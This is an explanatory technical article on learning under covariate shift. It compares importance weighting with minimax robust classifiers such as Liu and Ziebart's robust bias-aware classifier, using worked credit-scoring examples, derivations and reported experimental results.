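# Distributionally robust learning under covariate shift: how models can extrapolate cautiously to new domains and report their uncertainty

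## Covariate shift and why reweighting the training data is not enough

Distributionally robust learning trains a predictive model for use on a population that differs from the one its training data came from. It fits the model to perform as well as possible in the worst case consistent with the data, so the model's predictions become less certain where training data are sparse.

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives the example of a bank that has repayment records for the customers to whom it granted credit but none for the applicants it rejected. Suppose that the bank used to reject nearly everyone below a certain income, so its records contain hardly any low-income borrowers. It now wants to run a credit-scoring model trained on those records on everyone who applies. The model will still return a probability of default for a low-income applicant,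 but it does so by extending a pattern from richer borrowers to incomes where nobody has checked it, and the bank can't tell this from the probability alone.

### The basic terms

We write x for the inputs (income, age, debts) and y for the label (default or no default). The labelled training data come from the source distribution, P_src, which here covers accepted borrowers. The bank will use the model on the target distribution, P_trg, which covers all applicants. Covariate shift means that the inputs follow different distributions in source and target, while P(y|x), the probability of a label given the inputs, stays the same.

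That last condition is an assumption, and it may not hold. If loan officers noticed something in interviews that never reached the file, accepted and rejected applicants with identical files may default at different rates, which would be a conditional shift instead. Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives an example where the assumption is easier to believe. A model predicts lung cancer from smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes those habits. Fewer people smoke heavily, but the risk for a person with given habits stays the same (Storkey sets passive smoking aside).

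Two ratios compare the source and target distributions at an input x. The density ratio, r(x) = P_src(x)/P_trg(x), is small for inputs that are much rarer in the source than in the target. The importance weight is its inverse, w(x) = P_trg(x)/P_src(x). If low-income people make up 20% of applicants and 1% of past borrowers, their density ratio is 0.05 and their importance weight is 20. Many papers also call w the density ratio, so readers need to check which definition is being used. Overlap is the condition that every input likely under the target also has a reasonable probability under the source. It fails for the bank if the old rules excluded people with low incomes altogether.

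Log loss measures how good the predictions are, and entropy measures how confident they are. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A probability of 0.5 on the true label gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.99 gives about 0.01, and 0.01 gives 6.6. Entropy is the average log loss that a prediction would incur if its own probabilities were correct, which is 1 bit for fifty-fifty and 0.08 bits for 99 to 1. Target entropy is the average entropy over target inputs. If a model assigns 99% to one label on every target input but is right half the time, its target entropy is 0.08 bits and its log loss is 3.3 bits, and the gap between them measures its overconfidence.

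### When ordinary training fails

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on source data, which is sometimes the right thing to do even under covariate shift. Suppose the model is well specified, meaning that some setting θ* of its parameters reproduces the true P(y|x). At any input, the expected log loss of another setting exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is never negative. So θ* minimises the expected loss at every input, and therefore the average loss over both the source and target populations. Tian (2024) gives this proof in *Lecture 3* and credits the first analysis to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

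A misspecified model has no such setting, so its best fit depends on where the inputs lie. Suppose y = x² plus noise and the model is a straight line. If the source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), the best line is y = 1. If the target inputs follow N(2,1), the best line is y = 4x − 3. On the target, the source line has a mean squared error of 34, not counting the noise, compared with 2 for the target line. More source data will not help, because the fit will only get closer to y = 1.

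Even a correctly specified model loses accuracy when data are scarce, though less than one might expect. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that ordinary maximum likelihood on source data has an excess target loss of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to logarithmic factors, and that no other method improves on it by more than a constant factor. Here n is the number of source examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely source and target inputs determine the parameters. For a correctly specified straight line with source N(0,1) and target N(m,1), the trace is m² + 2, so a shift of three standard deviations makes the excess loss 5.5 times as large as it would be with no shift.

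How reassuring this is depends on whether real models are well specified. Ge and colleagues think that large modern models come close, since they can express almost any function. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had already given a reason for doubt. Even if the model family contained every computer program, a finite sample would only let the learner choose among programs up to a certain length, and the true program may be longer. The theorem also requires a sample size above a threshold that grows with the number of parameters, which a network with more parameters than examples may not meet. Low error far from the source data depends on an assumption about the form of the model, and source data alone cannot establish whether that assumption holds.

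### Importance weighting and its variance

The standard correction goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Its derivation takes two lines:

E_trg[loss] = Σₓ P_trg(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) loss(x,y)

= Σₓ P_src(x) w(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) loss(x,y) = E_src[w(x) loss(x,y)]

The first line writes out the average target loss. The second multiplies and divides by P_src(x), which is valid only if the source gives some probability to every input that can occur in the target. Both lines use the same P(y|x) because covariate shift assumes that it doesn't change. So the designer can train for the target without any target labels, by weighting each training example by w(x) and minimising the weighted loss. In the straight-line example, the weighted fit converges to y = 4x − 3. According to *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under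 covariate shift* (2026), importance weighting remains the predominant approach to inference under covariate shift, and some classical problems of missing data and causal inference have the same structure.

The weighted average is right in expectation, but it can be badly wrong in any one sample because a few examples with large weights can dominate it. The size of the error depends on the second moment of the weights, E_src[w²]. Dividing n by this second moment gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples needed for an equally stable average. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives this link between large second moments and small effective sample sizes.

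For source N(0,1) and target N(m,1) the calculation is short. The weight is w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), so w² = exp(2mx − m²). The average of exp(2mx) under N(0,1) is exp(2m²), and the second moment is therefore exp(2m² − m²) = exp(m²). With 10,000 source examples:

| Shift m, in standard deviations | Second moment of the weights | Effective sample size | Expected source examples above the target mean |
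|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 | 228 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1 | 13.5 |

At m = 3, half of the target population lies above a point that only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 training examples exceed, and about a fifth of it typically lies beyond the most extreme training example. Reweighting cannot add the missing examples. The effective sample size computed from the observed weights will also usually be larger than the true one, because most of the weights' second moment at m = 3 comes from inputs around x = 6, which a sample of 10,000 from the source will practically never contain.

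Small shifts across many inputs can have the same effect as a shift of three standard deviations in one input. With independent features, m² becomes the sum of the squared shifts, so a hundred features that each move by 0.3 standard deviations give exp(9), the same as the bottom row of the table.

A change of spread can be more damaging than a change of mean. If the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(0,s²), the second moment of the weights is 1/√(s²(2 − s²)) for s² between 1 and 2. It is only 2.3 at s² = 1.9 but becomes infinite at s² = 2, where the target's tails are so much fatter than the source's that rare, enormous weights keep the weighted average unstable even in large samples. For a target ten times as wide as the source, Cortes and colleagues found that the largest weight among n examples is of order n^0.99, which is nearly the sample size.

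Their general condition is that the second moment of the weights under the source, E_src[w²], must be finite. Under this condition, they proved that the gap between the true target loss and the weighted source loss shrinks at least as fast as n^(−3/8) times the square root of this second moment. If the weights are bounded above, the rate improves to n^(−1/2). Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, state the condition as a bound on the first moment of the weights under the target, which is equivalent because E_trg[w] = E_src[w²]. For two normal distributions, the condition holds only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's.

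Cortes and colleagues also ran an experiment with one ratio on each side of that threshold. Points inside a circle were positive and all others negative, and source and target were different mixtures of two normal distributions. The classifier had to be a straight line touching the circle, so the model was misspecified, which is the situation importance weighting is meant to handle. With the ratio at 0.75, learning succeeded fairly quickly. At 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples and varied widely over the 40 runs.

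Statisticians have long softened the weights to control their variance, for example by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the normal example with m = 3, λ = ½ lifts the effective sample size from 1 to about 1,050, but the softened weights turn the source into N(1.5,1), which is only halfway to the target. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, average over several exponents instead of picking one. They prove that when the model is misspecified, the result approaches the best possible mixture of the candidates as the sample grows. This is a sensible way to trade bias against variance, but every candidate is still a line fitted to the same source points.

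Liu and Ziebart observe that a classifier fitted mainly to a few heavily weighted points often makes overconfident predictions on the target. Nothing in the weighted objective makes the model's predictions less certain where the source has no examples. In practice, the weights are also estimates, which adds further error.

### From reweighting to the worst case

The confidence problem drew in AI safety researchers. Amodei and colleagues made distributional change one of their five research problems. Several of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones, often while being highly confident in their mistakes. They wanted a system that would often perform well on the new distribution and could tell when it was performing badly, so that it could act conservatively or ask a human. Importance weighting helps with the first aim when source and target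 are close, but does little for the second. They also objected to the covariate shift assumption itself, because nobody can test it without target labels and it could therefore let a system fail silently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still treats distributional change as distinct from giving a system the wrong objective, because a system may pursue the intended task and fail to carry over what it learned.

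Brian Ziebart, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, was working on the second aim with a safety research grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The Institute's interview *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (2018) gives the hypothetical example of a car's image detector that is right 80% of the time by day and 40% on a rainy night, with no drop in confidence. Ziebart had presented the proposed remedy on 5 January 2017 in a talk titled *Pessimism is Great for Machine Learning!* at the Institute's workshop for grant winners (programme in *Beneficial AI 2017*, Conn 2017). The talk mainly contrasted ordinary training, which takes the data as exact and minimises an approximation of the loss, with adversarial training, which keeps the exact loss and treats the data as approximate.

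The mathematical form of this pessimism is a minimax problem:

minimise over predictors the maximum over P in U of E_P[loss]

Here U is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions from which an adversary may choose the worst case. The solution is the predictor with the lowest loss that can be guaranteed for every distribution in U. If U is too small, it may leave out the true distribution, and then the guarantee doesn't hold, but a very large U makes the predictions useless. The two main ways to build U differ in which part of the distribution the adversary controls.

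Liu and Ziebart let the adversary choose the labels. The target inputs, here the applications the bank has on file, stay fixed. The adversary assigns a default probability to every kind of applicant, but certain averages, such as the default rate and the mean income of defaulters, must match what the bank measured among accepted borrowers. Low-income applicants barely affect those averages, so the adversary can give them almost any default rate. A predictor that assigns repayment a probability of 0.9 then risks 3.3 bits of log loss on each of them. A prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit whatever the adversary does, and it is the best available prediction where the data impose no constraint at all. The predictions are therefore uncertain where evidence is missing, which was the second of the two aims.

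The other choice is to let the adversary change who applies while leaving the recorded defaults alone, for example by shifting weight within the training sample towards the borrowers on whom the model does worst. Earlier minimax work on shift took this route. In a chapter of the same 2009 collection as Storkey's, Amir Globerson and colleagues had the adversary delete input features, and tested the resulting classifiers on handwritten digits and spam. With an input adversary, the designer does not need to know the target in advance, which is a practical advantage. But an adversary that can only reweight the sample cannot put weight on applicants outside it, so training against it does not make the model cautious about people the bank always refused.

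Anqi Liu, who developed the label version with Ziebart, explains on the project page *Distributionally Robust Learning under Covariate Shift* that it is preferred because an adversary over outputs gives a conservative measure of the model's uncertainty under shift, which helps in deciding what data to collect next. This version requires someone to know, or estimate well, what the target inputs look like. A bank can do that for past applicants it rejected if it kept their applications, but not for whoever may apply after the next recession, so an adversary over inputs is the more natural tool for that problem.

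## Training against the worst-case labels

Liu and Ziebart set up their method as a game between two players. A predictor goes first and chooses P̂(y|x), a probability for every label at every input. An adversary then replies with its own distribution, Q(y|x), which serves as the truth. The predictor pays the average log loss over target inputs:

loss(Q, P̂) = Σₓ P_trg(x) Σᵧ Q(y|x) [−log P̂(y|x)]

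The designer limits the adversary by picking some statistics f(x,y), usually called features, measuring their averages c on the labelled source data, and requiring Q to reproduce them:

Σₓ P_src(x) Σᵧ Q(y|x) f(x,y) = c

In the bank example, y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, so f = (y, y × income) fixes the default rate and the mean income of defaulters. The adversary can raise the loss so much through its labels for low-income applicants because the constraints are averages over past borrowers, while the loss is an average over applicants. Liu and Ziebart call the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss the robust bias-aware classifier.

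### A small example

In the earlier example, low-income people make up 1% of past borrowers and 20% of applicants. Suppose that 5% of past borrowers defaulted and that the bank uses this rate as its only statistic. An ordinary model fitted to the rate predicts 5% for everyone. The adversary can make every low-income person default. Those defaults account for one of the five percentage points, so everyone else defaults at about 4%. The 5% prediction then loses an average of 1.06 bits per applicant, compared with 1 bit for predicting 50% for everyone.

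The robust classifier predicts a 47% chance of default for low-income applicants and 4.6% for the rest. Its loss is 0.41 bits whether all low-income applicants default, none do, or 5% do, like everyone else. In the 5% case, the flat prediction would have lost only 0.29 bits. Caution therefore increases the bank's loss by 0.13 bits when the old pattern carries over, and reduces it by 0.65 bits when the pattern fails in the worst way.

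### Why the worst case has maximum entropy

Suppose the adversary had to choose its labelling Q before the predictor responded. The predictor would do best to predict Q itself, since any other prediction adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence to the loss. The remaining loss is the entropy of Q averaged over target inputs, so the adversary would choose the permitted labelling with the highest target entropy.

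The game has the same value whether the learner or the adversary moves first. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, showed that, under general conditions, the distribution with maximum entropy also minimises the worst-case log loss. They trace this result to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. When the constraints are averages, their proof takes only a few lines, and it carries over to covariate shift once the density ratio is included.

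The first step is to find the labelling with maximum target entropy. Attach a multiplier θ to the statistics and a multiplier μ(x) to the requirement that the probabilities at x sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(y|x) to zero gives

−P_trg(x) [log Q(y|x) + 1] + P_src(x) θ·f(x,y) + μ(x) = 0

Dividing by P_trg(x) turns the factor P_src(x) into the density ratio r(x). Everything that does not depend on y goes into a normalising term Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one:

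P̂(y|x) = exp(r(x) θ·f(x,y)) / Z(x)

The density ratio appears because changing the labels at x affects the entropy in proportion to P_trg(x) and the statistics in proportion to P_src(x).

The second step is to check that this P̂ is also the predictor's best choice. Its loss against any permitted Q is

loss(Q, P̂) = Σₓ P_trg(x) log Z(x) − θ·Σₓ P_trg(x) r(x) Σᵧ Q(y|x) f(x,y)

= Σₓ P_trg(x) log Z(x) − θ·c

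The second line follows because P_trg(x) r(x) = P_src(x), which turns the last sum into the source average that every permitted Q must match. The result no longer depends on Q, so P̂ has the same loss against every permitted labelling, which is why the bank's loss was 0.41 bits all three times. One of those labellings is P̂ itself, so this loss must equal P̂'s own target entropy. Any other predictor would have at least this much loss if the labels followed P̂, so none can have a lower worst-case loss.

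If covariate shift holds and c contains the exact source averages, the true P(y|x) is one of the permitted labellings, and the model's average uncertainty on the target equals its actual log loss. Grünwald and Dawid took no position on whether worst-case reasoning is a good basis for inference, and warned that minimax methods have problems of their own. The proof establishes the best guarantee for a given set of constraints, but a designer may still prefer a method that typically performs better.

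With no shift, r(x) is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to logistic regression, as *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (2019) explains. Importance weighting also follows from the game if the designer assumes that the reweighted source statistics hold on the target.

### How the density ratio sets the confidence

With two labels, the log-odds of the prediction are r(x) times the difference between the two values of θ·f(x,y). Suppose that this difference is 4:

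| Density ratio r(x) | Log-odds | Probability of the favoured label | Log loss if that label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | more than 0.9999 | 57.7 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 5.8 bits |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.9 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 1.03 bits |

The last two rows show the intended behaviour. As source examples become rarer relative to the target, the prediction moves towards fifty-fifty, and it reaches it only where the source has no examples.

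The top row shows the opposite extreme, where the source has many examples and the target few. There the classifier becomes nearly certain, even if the labels are noisy. This also follows from the game, because the adversary has to match the statistics somewhere and loses the least entropy by doing so where the target has few examples. Such inputs are rare in the target, so the average loss can stay low. But the guarantee covers only the average, and an individual applicant of this kind can still get a very overconfident prediction.

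Large ratios are also hard to avoid. Whenever the target covers the whole source, r(x) averages 1 over the target, so if it is small in one place, it must exceed 1 in another. In the earlier example with source N(0,1) and target N(3,1), r is about 90 at the centre of the source and 0.011 at the centre of the target. If θ·f favours a label equally at both points, and the log-odds are 4 at the source's centre, they are 0.0005 at the target's. With a shift this large, the classifier gives the labels nearly equal probability for most target inputs.

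Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, list this overconfidence as a weakness of the robust approach, which Anqi Liu had developed earlier. Their remedy caps both ratios. In its simplest form, the prediction uses min(r(x), 1) in place of r(x), and each training example gets the weight min(w(x), 1) in the statistics. The constraints remain correct because P_trg(x) min(r(x), 1) and P_src(x) min(w(x), 1) both equal the smaller of the two densities. Source examples that hardly matter for the target then count for less, and a large ratio can no longer inflate the confidence.

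### Features as constraints on the adversary

How cautious the classifier is depends on the statistics the adversary must match as well as on the density ratio. Suppose the bank adds a second statistic, which equals 1 for a low-income borrower who defaulted and 0 for everyone else. The adversary must now also match the default rate among low-income borrowers. If 5% of them defaulted, the classifier predicts a 5% chance of default for low-income applicants, although their density ratio is still 0.05. Training offsets the small ratio with a large θ.

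With 10,000 past borrowers, that rate would rest on only 100 people. In practice, the designer allows for sampling error by letting the adversary miss each average by a small margin. The second statistic averages 0.0005 over all borrowers, so a margin of another 0.0005, about two standard errors, lets the low-income default rate reach 10%. That is still far below the 47% that the classifier predicted without the second statistic. The classifier's uncertainty therefore depends partly on the designer's choice of features, not only on how much data the bank has.

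Features thus constrain the adversary here, whereas in ordinary training they determine how the model extrapolates. Liu and Ziebart advise choosing features that stop the adversary from pushing all the certainty away from the target. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) illustrates the effect on synthetic data with two inputs. With first-order features, the classifier had a target log loss of 0.74 and a target entropy of 0.93. Adding second- and third-order features lowered these to 0.53 and 0.73. The paper makes a similar comparison using kernels, which supply a very large set of features without listing them one by one. More features helped there even though the true boundary between the classes was a straight line, because each one further constrained the adversary. Adding features still risks overfitting, since every added average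 has to be estimated from the same source sample.

### Training with source labels only

The designer wants the θ that gives the highest log-likelihood on the target, where there are no labels. From the formula for P̂, this log-likelihood is θ·c − Σₓ P_trg(x) log Z(x), and its gradient with respect to θ is

c − Σₓ P_trg(x) r(x) Σᵧ P̂(y|x) f(x,y) = c − Σₓ P_src(x) Σᵧ P̂(y|x) f(x,y)

The density ratio again turns a target average into a source average. The gradient is the difference between the statistics observed in the source data and those the model predicts for the same inputs. It contains no target labels or importance weights. With 10,000 source examples and a shift of three standard deviations, reweighting had an effective sample size of 1, whereas this gradient counts all 10,000 examples equally. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart note that importance weighting approximates the objective, while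 this method keeps the exact objective and approximates only its gradient.

Liu and Ziebart's algorithm is ordinary gradient ascent:

1. Set θ to zero.
2. For each source input xᵢ and each label y, compute the score r(xᵢ) θ·f(xᵢ,y).
3. Exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum over labels to get P̂(y|xᵢ).
4. Average f(xᵢ,y) over all source inputs, weighting the labels by P̂(y|xᵢ), and subtract the result from c.
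5. Subtract the gradient of a penalty ε‖θ‖, and move θ a small step in the resulting direction.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the steps become negligible.

The problem is convex, so the procedure reaches the global optimum. The penalty corresponds to the margin ε that the adversary gets on each average, and the designer can set ε from the sampling error of those averages. This helps in practice because designers usually choose a penalty by trying several on held-out data, which here would require target labels.

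### The 2014 experiments

Liu and Ziebart tested the classifier on four datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning data. For each one they drew 50 biased source samples, giving every example a random probability of selection that depended on its inputs, and 50 unbiased target samples. They compared the robust classifier with logistic regression and with reweighted logistic regression, using the same first- and second-order statistics for all three. In their reply to the conference's reviewers, Liu and Ziebart gave these average log losses, in bits:

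| Dataset | Task | Logistic regression | Reweighted | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | edible or poisonous | 3.90 | 2.98 | 0.95 |
| Car | acceptable or not | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Tic-tac-toe | whether X has won | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Nursery | application not recommended, or any other outcome | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

A uniform guess scores 1.0. The robust classifier beat this on all four datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. The other two methods did worse than a uniform guess on the first three datasets, even though Liu and Ziebart gave them the penalty that worked best for them. On Nursery, both clearly beat the robust classifier.

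One reviewer objected that in most cases the robust classifier was "only marginally better" than a uniform guess. That is fair for Mushroom and Tic-tac-toe, where it gained 0.05 and 0.03 bits. Liu and Ziebart replied that beating the uniform guess at all is hard on tasks where the standard methods do worse than it, and that real systems need predictors that can answer "I don't know" when appropriate. They also pointed to the individual Car samples, which contradict the idea that reweighting does even better whenever the robust method does well. On three of the datasets, the classifier's main benefit was avoiding confident mistakes, and only on Car did it also learn a useful amount about the target.

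The results on the Nursery dataset led Liu and Ziebart to say that the method is not a panacea. Logistic regression assumes that a pattern found in one part of the input space continues into the rest, which was roughly true for Nursery. The robust classifier does not make that assumption, so it was less accurate than the other methods. Liu and Ziebart cite the No Free Lunch theorem, David Wolpert's result that no learning algorithm beats another on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible labellings. A designer with good reason to trust the extrapolation should use it.

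The experiments were also easier than real use in one respect, because Liu and Ziebart had created the bias themselves and used the selection probabilities to help estimate the two input distributions. The bank has no record of how its past borrowers came to differ from its applicants.

Log loss rewards caution, so error rates are a useful second measure. For a given θ, the density ratio multiplies the scores of all labels at x by the same positive number, so, as Segovia-Martín and colleagues point out, one can pick the highest-scoring label without knowing the ratio at that input. The ratio does affect which θ the training arrives at, but the effect on errors in their experiments was mixed. Across 21 test scenarios, the robust classifier had a lower average error than reweighting in 11, a higher one in 8 and the same in 2. Their capped version had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 17.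 These results suggest that the original method mainly improves the stated probabilities. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) extends the game to losses other than log loss.

### Staying with the source classifier unless every labelling favours a change

A different way to be pessimistic is to ask whether adapting to the target could make things worse than doing nothing. Kouw and Loog (2017), in *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation*, start from the source classifier h_S, which is what ordinary training on the source data produces. They then solve

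minimise over h the maximum over q of (1/m) Σⱼ [loss(h; zⱼ, qⱼ) − loss(h_S; zⱼ, qⱼ)]

where z₁ to z_m are the unlabelled target inputs and q assigns label probabilities to each of them. The adversary can choose any q, with no source statistics to match. Keeping h = h_S makes the expression zero whatever the adversary does, so the solution can never be above zero. If it is below zero, the new classifier has a lower loss than h_S under every possible labelling, including the true one. The guarantee does not rely on covariate shift, because it assumes nothing about how source and target are related.

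Such a strong guarantee leaves little room to improve on the source classifier. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*, studied the same kind of comparison for learners that have both labelled and unlabelled data, and proved that no guaranteed improvement is possible for logistic regression and support vector machines. With logistic regression, the adversary can label every unlabelled input with the probabilities that the existing classifier predicts, and any change to the classifier then increases the loss. The same argument applies to log loss on target inputs, so Kouw and Loog's method would always return the source classifier if it used the loss from Liu and Ziebart's game.

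Kouw and Loog use squared loss and discriminant analysis instead. Discriminant analysis fits a normal distribution to the inputs of each class, and they proved that its target loss almost surely falls. But this loss also measures how well the model describes the inputs, and moving the fitted distributions towards the target improves that description whatever the labels are. The guaranteed gain may therefore have little to do with predicting labels. Kouw and Loog acknowledge that a lower loss need not mean fewer errors, and that the guarantee covers only the target inputs used in training.

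They compared the two kinds of pessimism on heart disease data from four locations, training on one and testing on another. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Over the 12 training-test pairs, the robust bias-aware classifier averaged 0.53 and their squared-loss version averaged 0.73. But in 9 of the pairs, the squared-loss version had the same target loss as the source classifier to three decimal places. Most of its success came from leaving the source classifier almost unchanged while the other methods made harmful changes.

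This was a hard test for the robust bias-aware classifier. One class made up 46% of the patients in Ohio and 93% in Switzerland, and the share of missing measurements differed greatly between hospitals. P(y|x) probably differed as well, in which case the classifier's guarantee does not apply. The classifier did far better in *Target Contrastive Pessimistic Discriminant Analysis* (Kouw and Loog, 2018), where the task was to predict the next day's rain at one Australian weather station from data collected at another. It averaged 0.83 over 12 pairs of stations, level with Kouw and Loog's own methods, while a standard reweighting method averaged 0.68.

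Kouw and Loog also criticise the robust bias-aware classifier for losing predictive power where the source has little data, and consider it poorly suited to very different domains. The loss of confidence is deliberate, but they are right that it limits what the classifier can be used for. If the bank has to decide on every low-income application, a prediction of 47% is a reason to find out more, but it does little to help the bank choose between applicants.

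### What the method needs

The robust bias-aware classifier needs the density ratio r(x) at every source example during training and at every target input where it predicts. Estimating this ratio requires unlabelled inputs from the target or some other knowledge of P_trg. The target should also cover the source, since r(x) has no finite value at a source input that can never occur in the target.

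A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that a small error in this classifier can cause a very large error in the importance weight where the source has little data. Suppose the two samples are the same size and an input has a 0.99 probability of coming from the target, but the classifier estimates 0.9999. The importance weight rises from 99 to 9,999. Its inverse, the density ratio, falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the robust prediction is close to fifty-fifty in both cases.

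The robust classifier is vulnerable to the reverse error. If the true probability is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.0001, the density ratio rises from 99 to 9,999. This happens at inputs that are common in the source and therefore strongly influence the fit. Liu and Ziebart bounded the ratio in their experiments to limit the damage from such errors.

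## Choosing how far the model may extrapolate

The robust bias-aware classifier did worse than logistic regression on the Nursery data because the pattern in the source data continued into the target data and the classifier did not use it. A designer who expects a pattern to continue can build that expectation into the constraints on the adversary. With each constraint, the designer assumes that an average measured on source data also holds for some population of inputs, and can choose both the average and the population.

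### The generalisation distribution

In *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, Liu and Ziebart call this population the generalisation distribution, P_gen. The adversary's labels must reproduce the chosen averages when the inputs follow P_gen:

Σₓ P_gen(x) Σᵧ Q(y|x) f(x,y) = E_src[(P_gen(x)/P_src(x)) f(x,y)]

The right-hand side is a reweighted average over the labelled source data, so it needs no target labels. Solving the game as before gives

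P̂(y|x) = exp((P_gen(x)/P_trg(x)) θ·f(x,y)) / Z(x)

Setting P_gen = P_src removes the weights on the statistics and makes the factor in the exponent equal to the density ratio r(x). This gives the robust bias-aware classifier, the most cautious model in the family. Setting P_gen = P_trg makes the factor 1 everywhere and applies full importance weights to the statistics, which gives importance-weighted logistic regression. Any other choice falls between these two.

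The bank example shows what happens in between. Low-income people again make up 1% of 10,000 past borrowers and 20% of applicants, and the default rate is the only statistic. Suppose 5% of past borrowers in each income group defaulted, so the reweighted rate is 5% for every choice of P_gen.

| Low-income share in P_gen | Effective sample size | Predicted default rate, low income | Predicted default rate, others | Guaranteed log loss (bits) |
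|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (source) | 10,000 | 47% | 4.6% | 0.41 |
| 5% | 8,600 | 33% | 3.5% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 5,500 | 19% | 3.5% | 0.31 |
| 20% (target) | 2,150 | 5% | 5% | 0.29 |

Each row's guarantee holds only if that row's constraint is true. Under covariate shift, with unlimited data and a source that covers P_gen, all four constraints are true and the bottom row is the best. With 10,000 borrowers, the bottom row depends heavily on the 100 who had low incomes and whether they resemble the low-income people now applying.

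Suppose the 5% default rate doesn't carry over to all low-income applicants, because loan officers lent only to the ones who impressed them, and the true rate is 40%. The fully reweighted model then loses an average of 1.77 bits per low-income applicant, and the most cautious model loses 0.99. If the 5% rate does carry over, the losses are 0.29 and 0.92. The two models do equally well at a default rate of about 21%, so a bank that is confident the true rate is below 21% is better off extrapolating with the fully reweighted model.

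Liu and Ziebart found a similar trade-off in a synthetic example where the target distribution surrounded the source and 5% of the labels were flipped. Target log loss fell as they widened P_gen beyond the source, but rose again when P_gen reached the full target, because the model then extended the noise in a few source points across the whole space.

### Trusting only some of the inputs

A single P_gen treats all features alike, which is a problem when there are many. In the earlier example, a hundred independent features each shift by 0.3 standard deviations. At the centre of the target distribution, the density ratio is 0.96 for any one feature but 0.011 for all hundred together. The robust classifier uses the joint ratio, so it predicts close to fifty-fifty even though no single feature has moved much.

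Liu and Ziebart's remedy is to divide the inputs into feature views, which are groups of inputs with their own statistics, and to let the designer trust some views more than others. For a trusted view x_v, the generalisation distribution takes x_v from the source and the remaining inputs from the target:

P_gen(x) = P_src(x_v) P_trg(x_rest | x_v)

Dividing by P_trg(x) cancels the second factor and leaves the density ratio of the view alone. The prediction becomes

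P̂(y|x) ∝ exp( [P_src(x_v)/P_trg(x_v)] θ_v·f_v(x_v,y) + r(x) θ_o·f_o(x,y) )

where f_v holds the statistics of the trusted view and f_o those of everything else. If a trusted feature contributes log-odds of 4, its contribution at the target's centre shrinks only to 3.8. Under the joint ratio it would shrink to 0.04.

Even when a view has hardly shifted, the model has to importance-weight that view's statistics before trusting them, while staying cautious about the rest. Suppose applicants have the same ages as past borrowers but lower incomes. The default rate at a given age will then differ between the two groups, even though P(y|x) is the same for both. Before the bank can use a statistic based on age, it has to reweight the borrowers of each age to match the incomes of applicants of that age. The weights are P_trg(x_rest | x_v)/P_src(x_rest | x_v), and they can vary almost as much as full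 importance weights. In the hundred-feature example, they would reduce 10,000 source examples to an effective sample size of about one.

Liu and Ziebart tested the method on four UCI datasets, drawing 30 biased samples from each, with 100 training and 100 test examples per sample. They treated every input as a separate view. The average log losses, with the loss of a uniform guess for comparison, were:

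| Dataset | Uniform guess | Fully cautious | Feature views | Reweighted | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.585 | 1.105 | 1.039 | 1.299 | 1.385 |
| Vertebral | 1.585 | 0.830 | 0.577 | 0.810 | 0.811 |
| Vehicle | 2.000 | 1.82 | 1.68 | 2.59 | 2.82 |
| Spam | 1.000 | 1.804 | 0.853 | 0.969 | 1.981 |

Feature views had the lowest average log loss on all four datasets, although the gain over the fully cautious model on Seed was not statistically significant. On Spam, the fully cautious model's log loss was 1.804, above its guaranteed limit. That limit is the model's target entropy, which can't exceed 1 bit with two labels. The guarantee assumes that the density ratio is exact, but Liu and Ziebart had to estimate both the ratio and the statistics from a few hundred examples at most, each with 57 inputs, so errors in those estimates are the likely cause.

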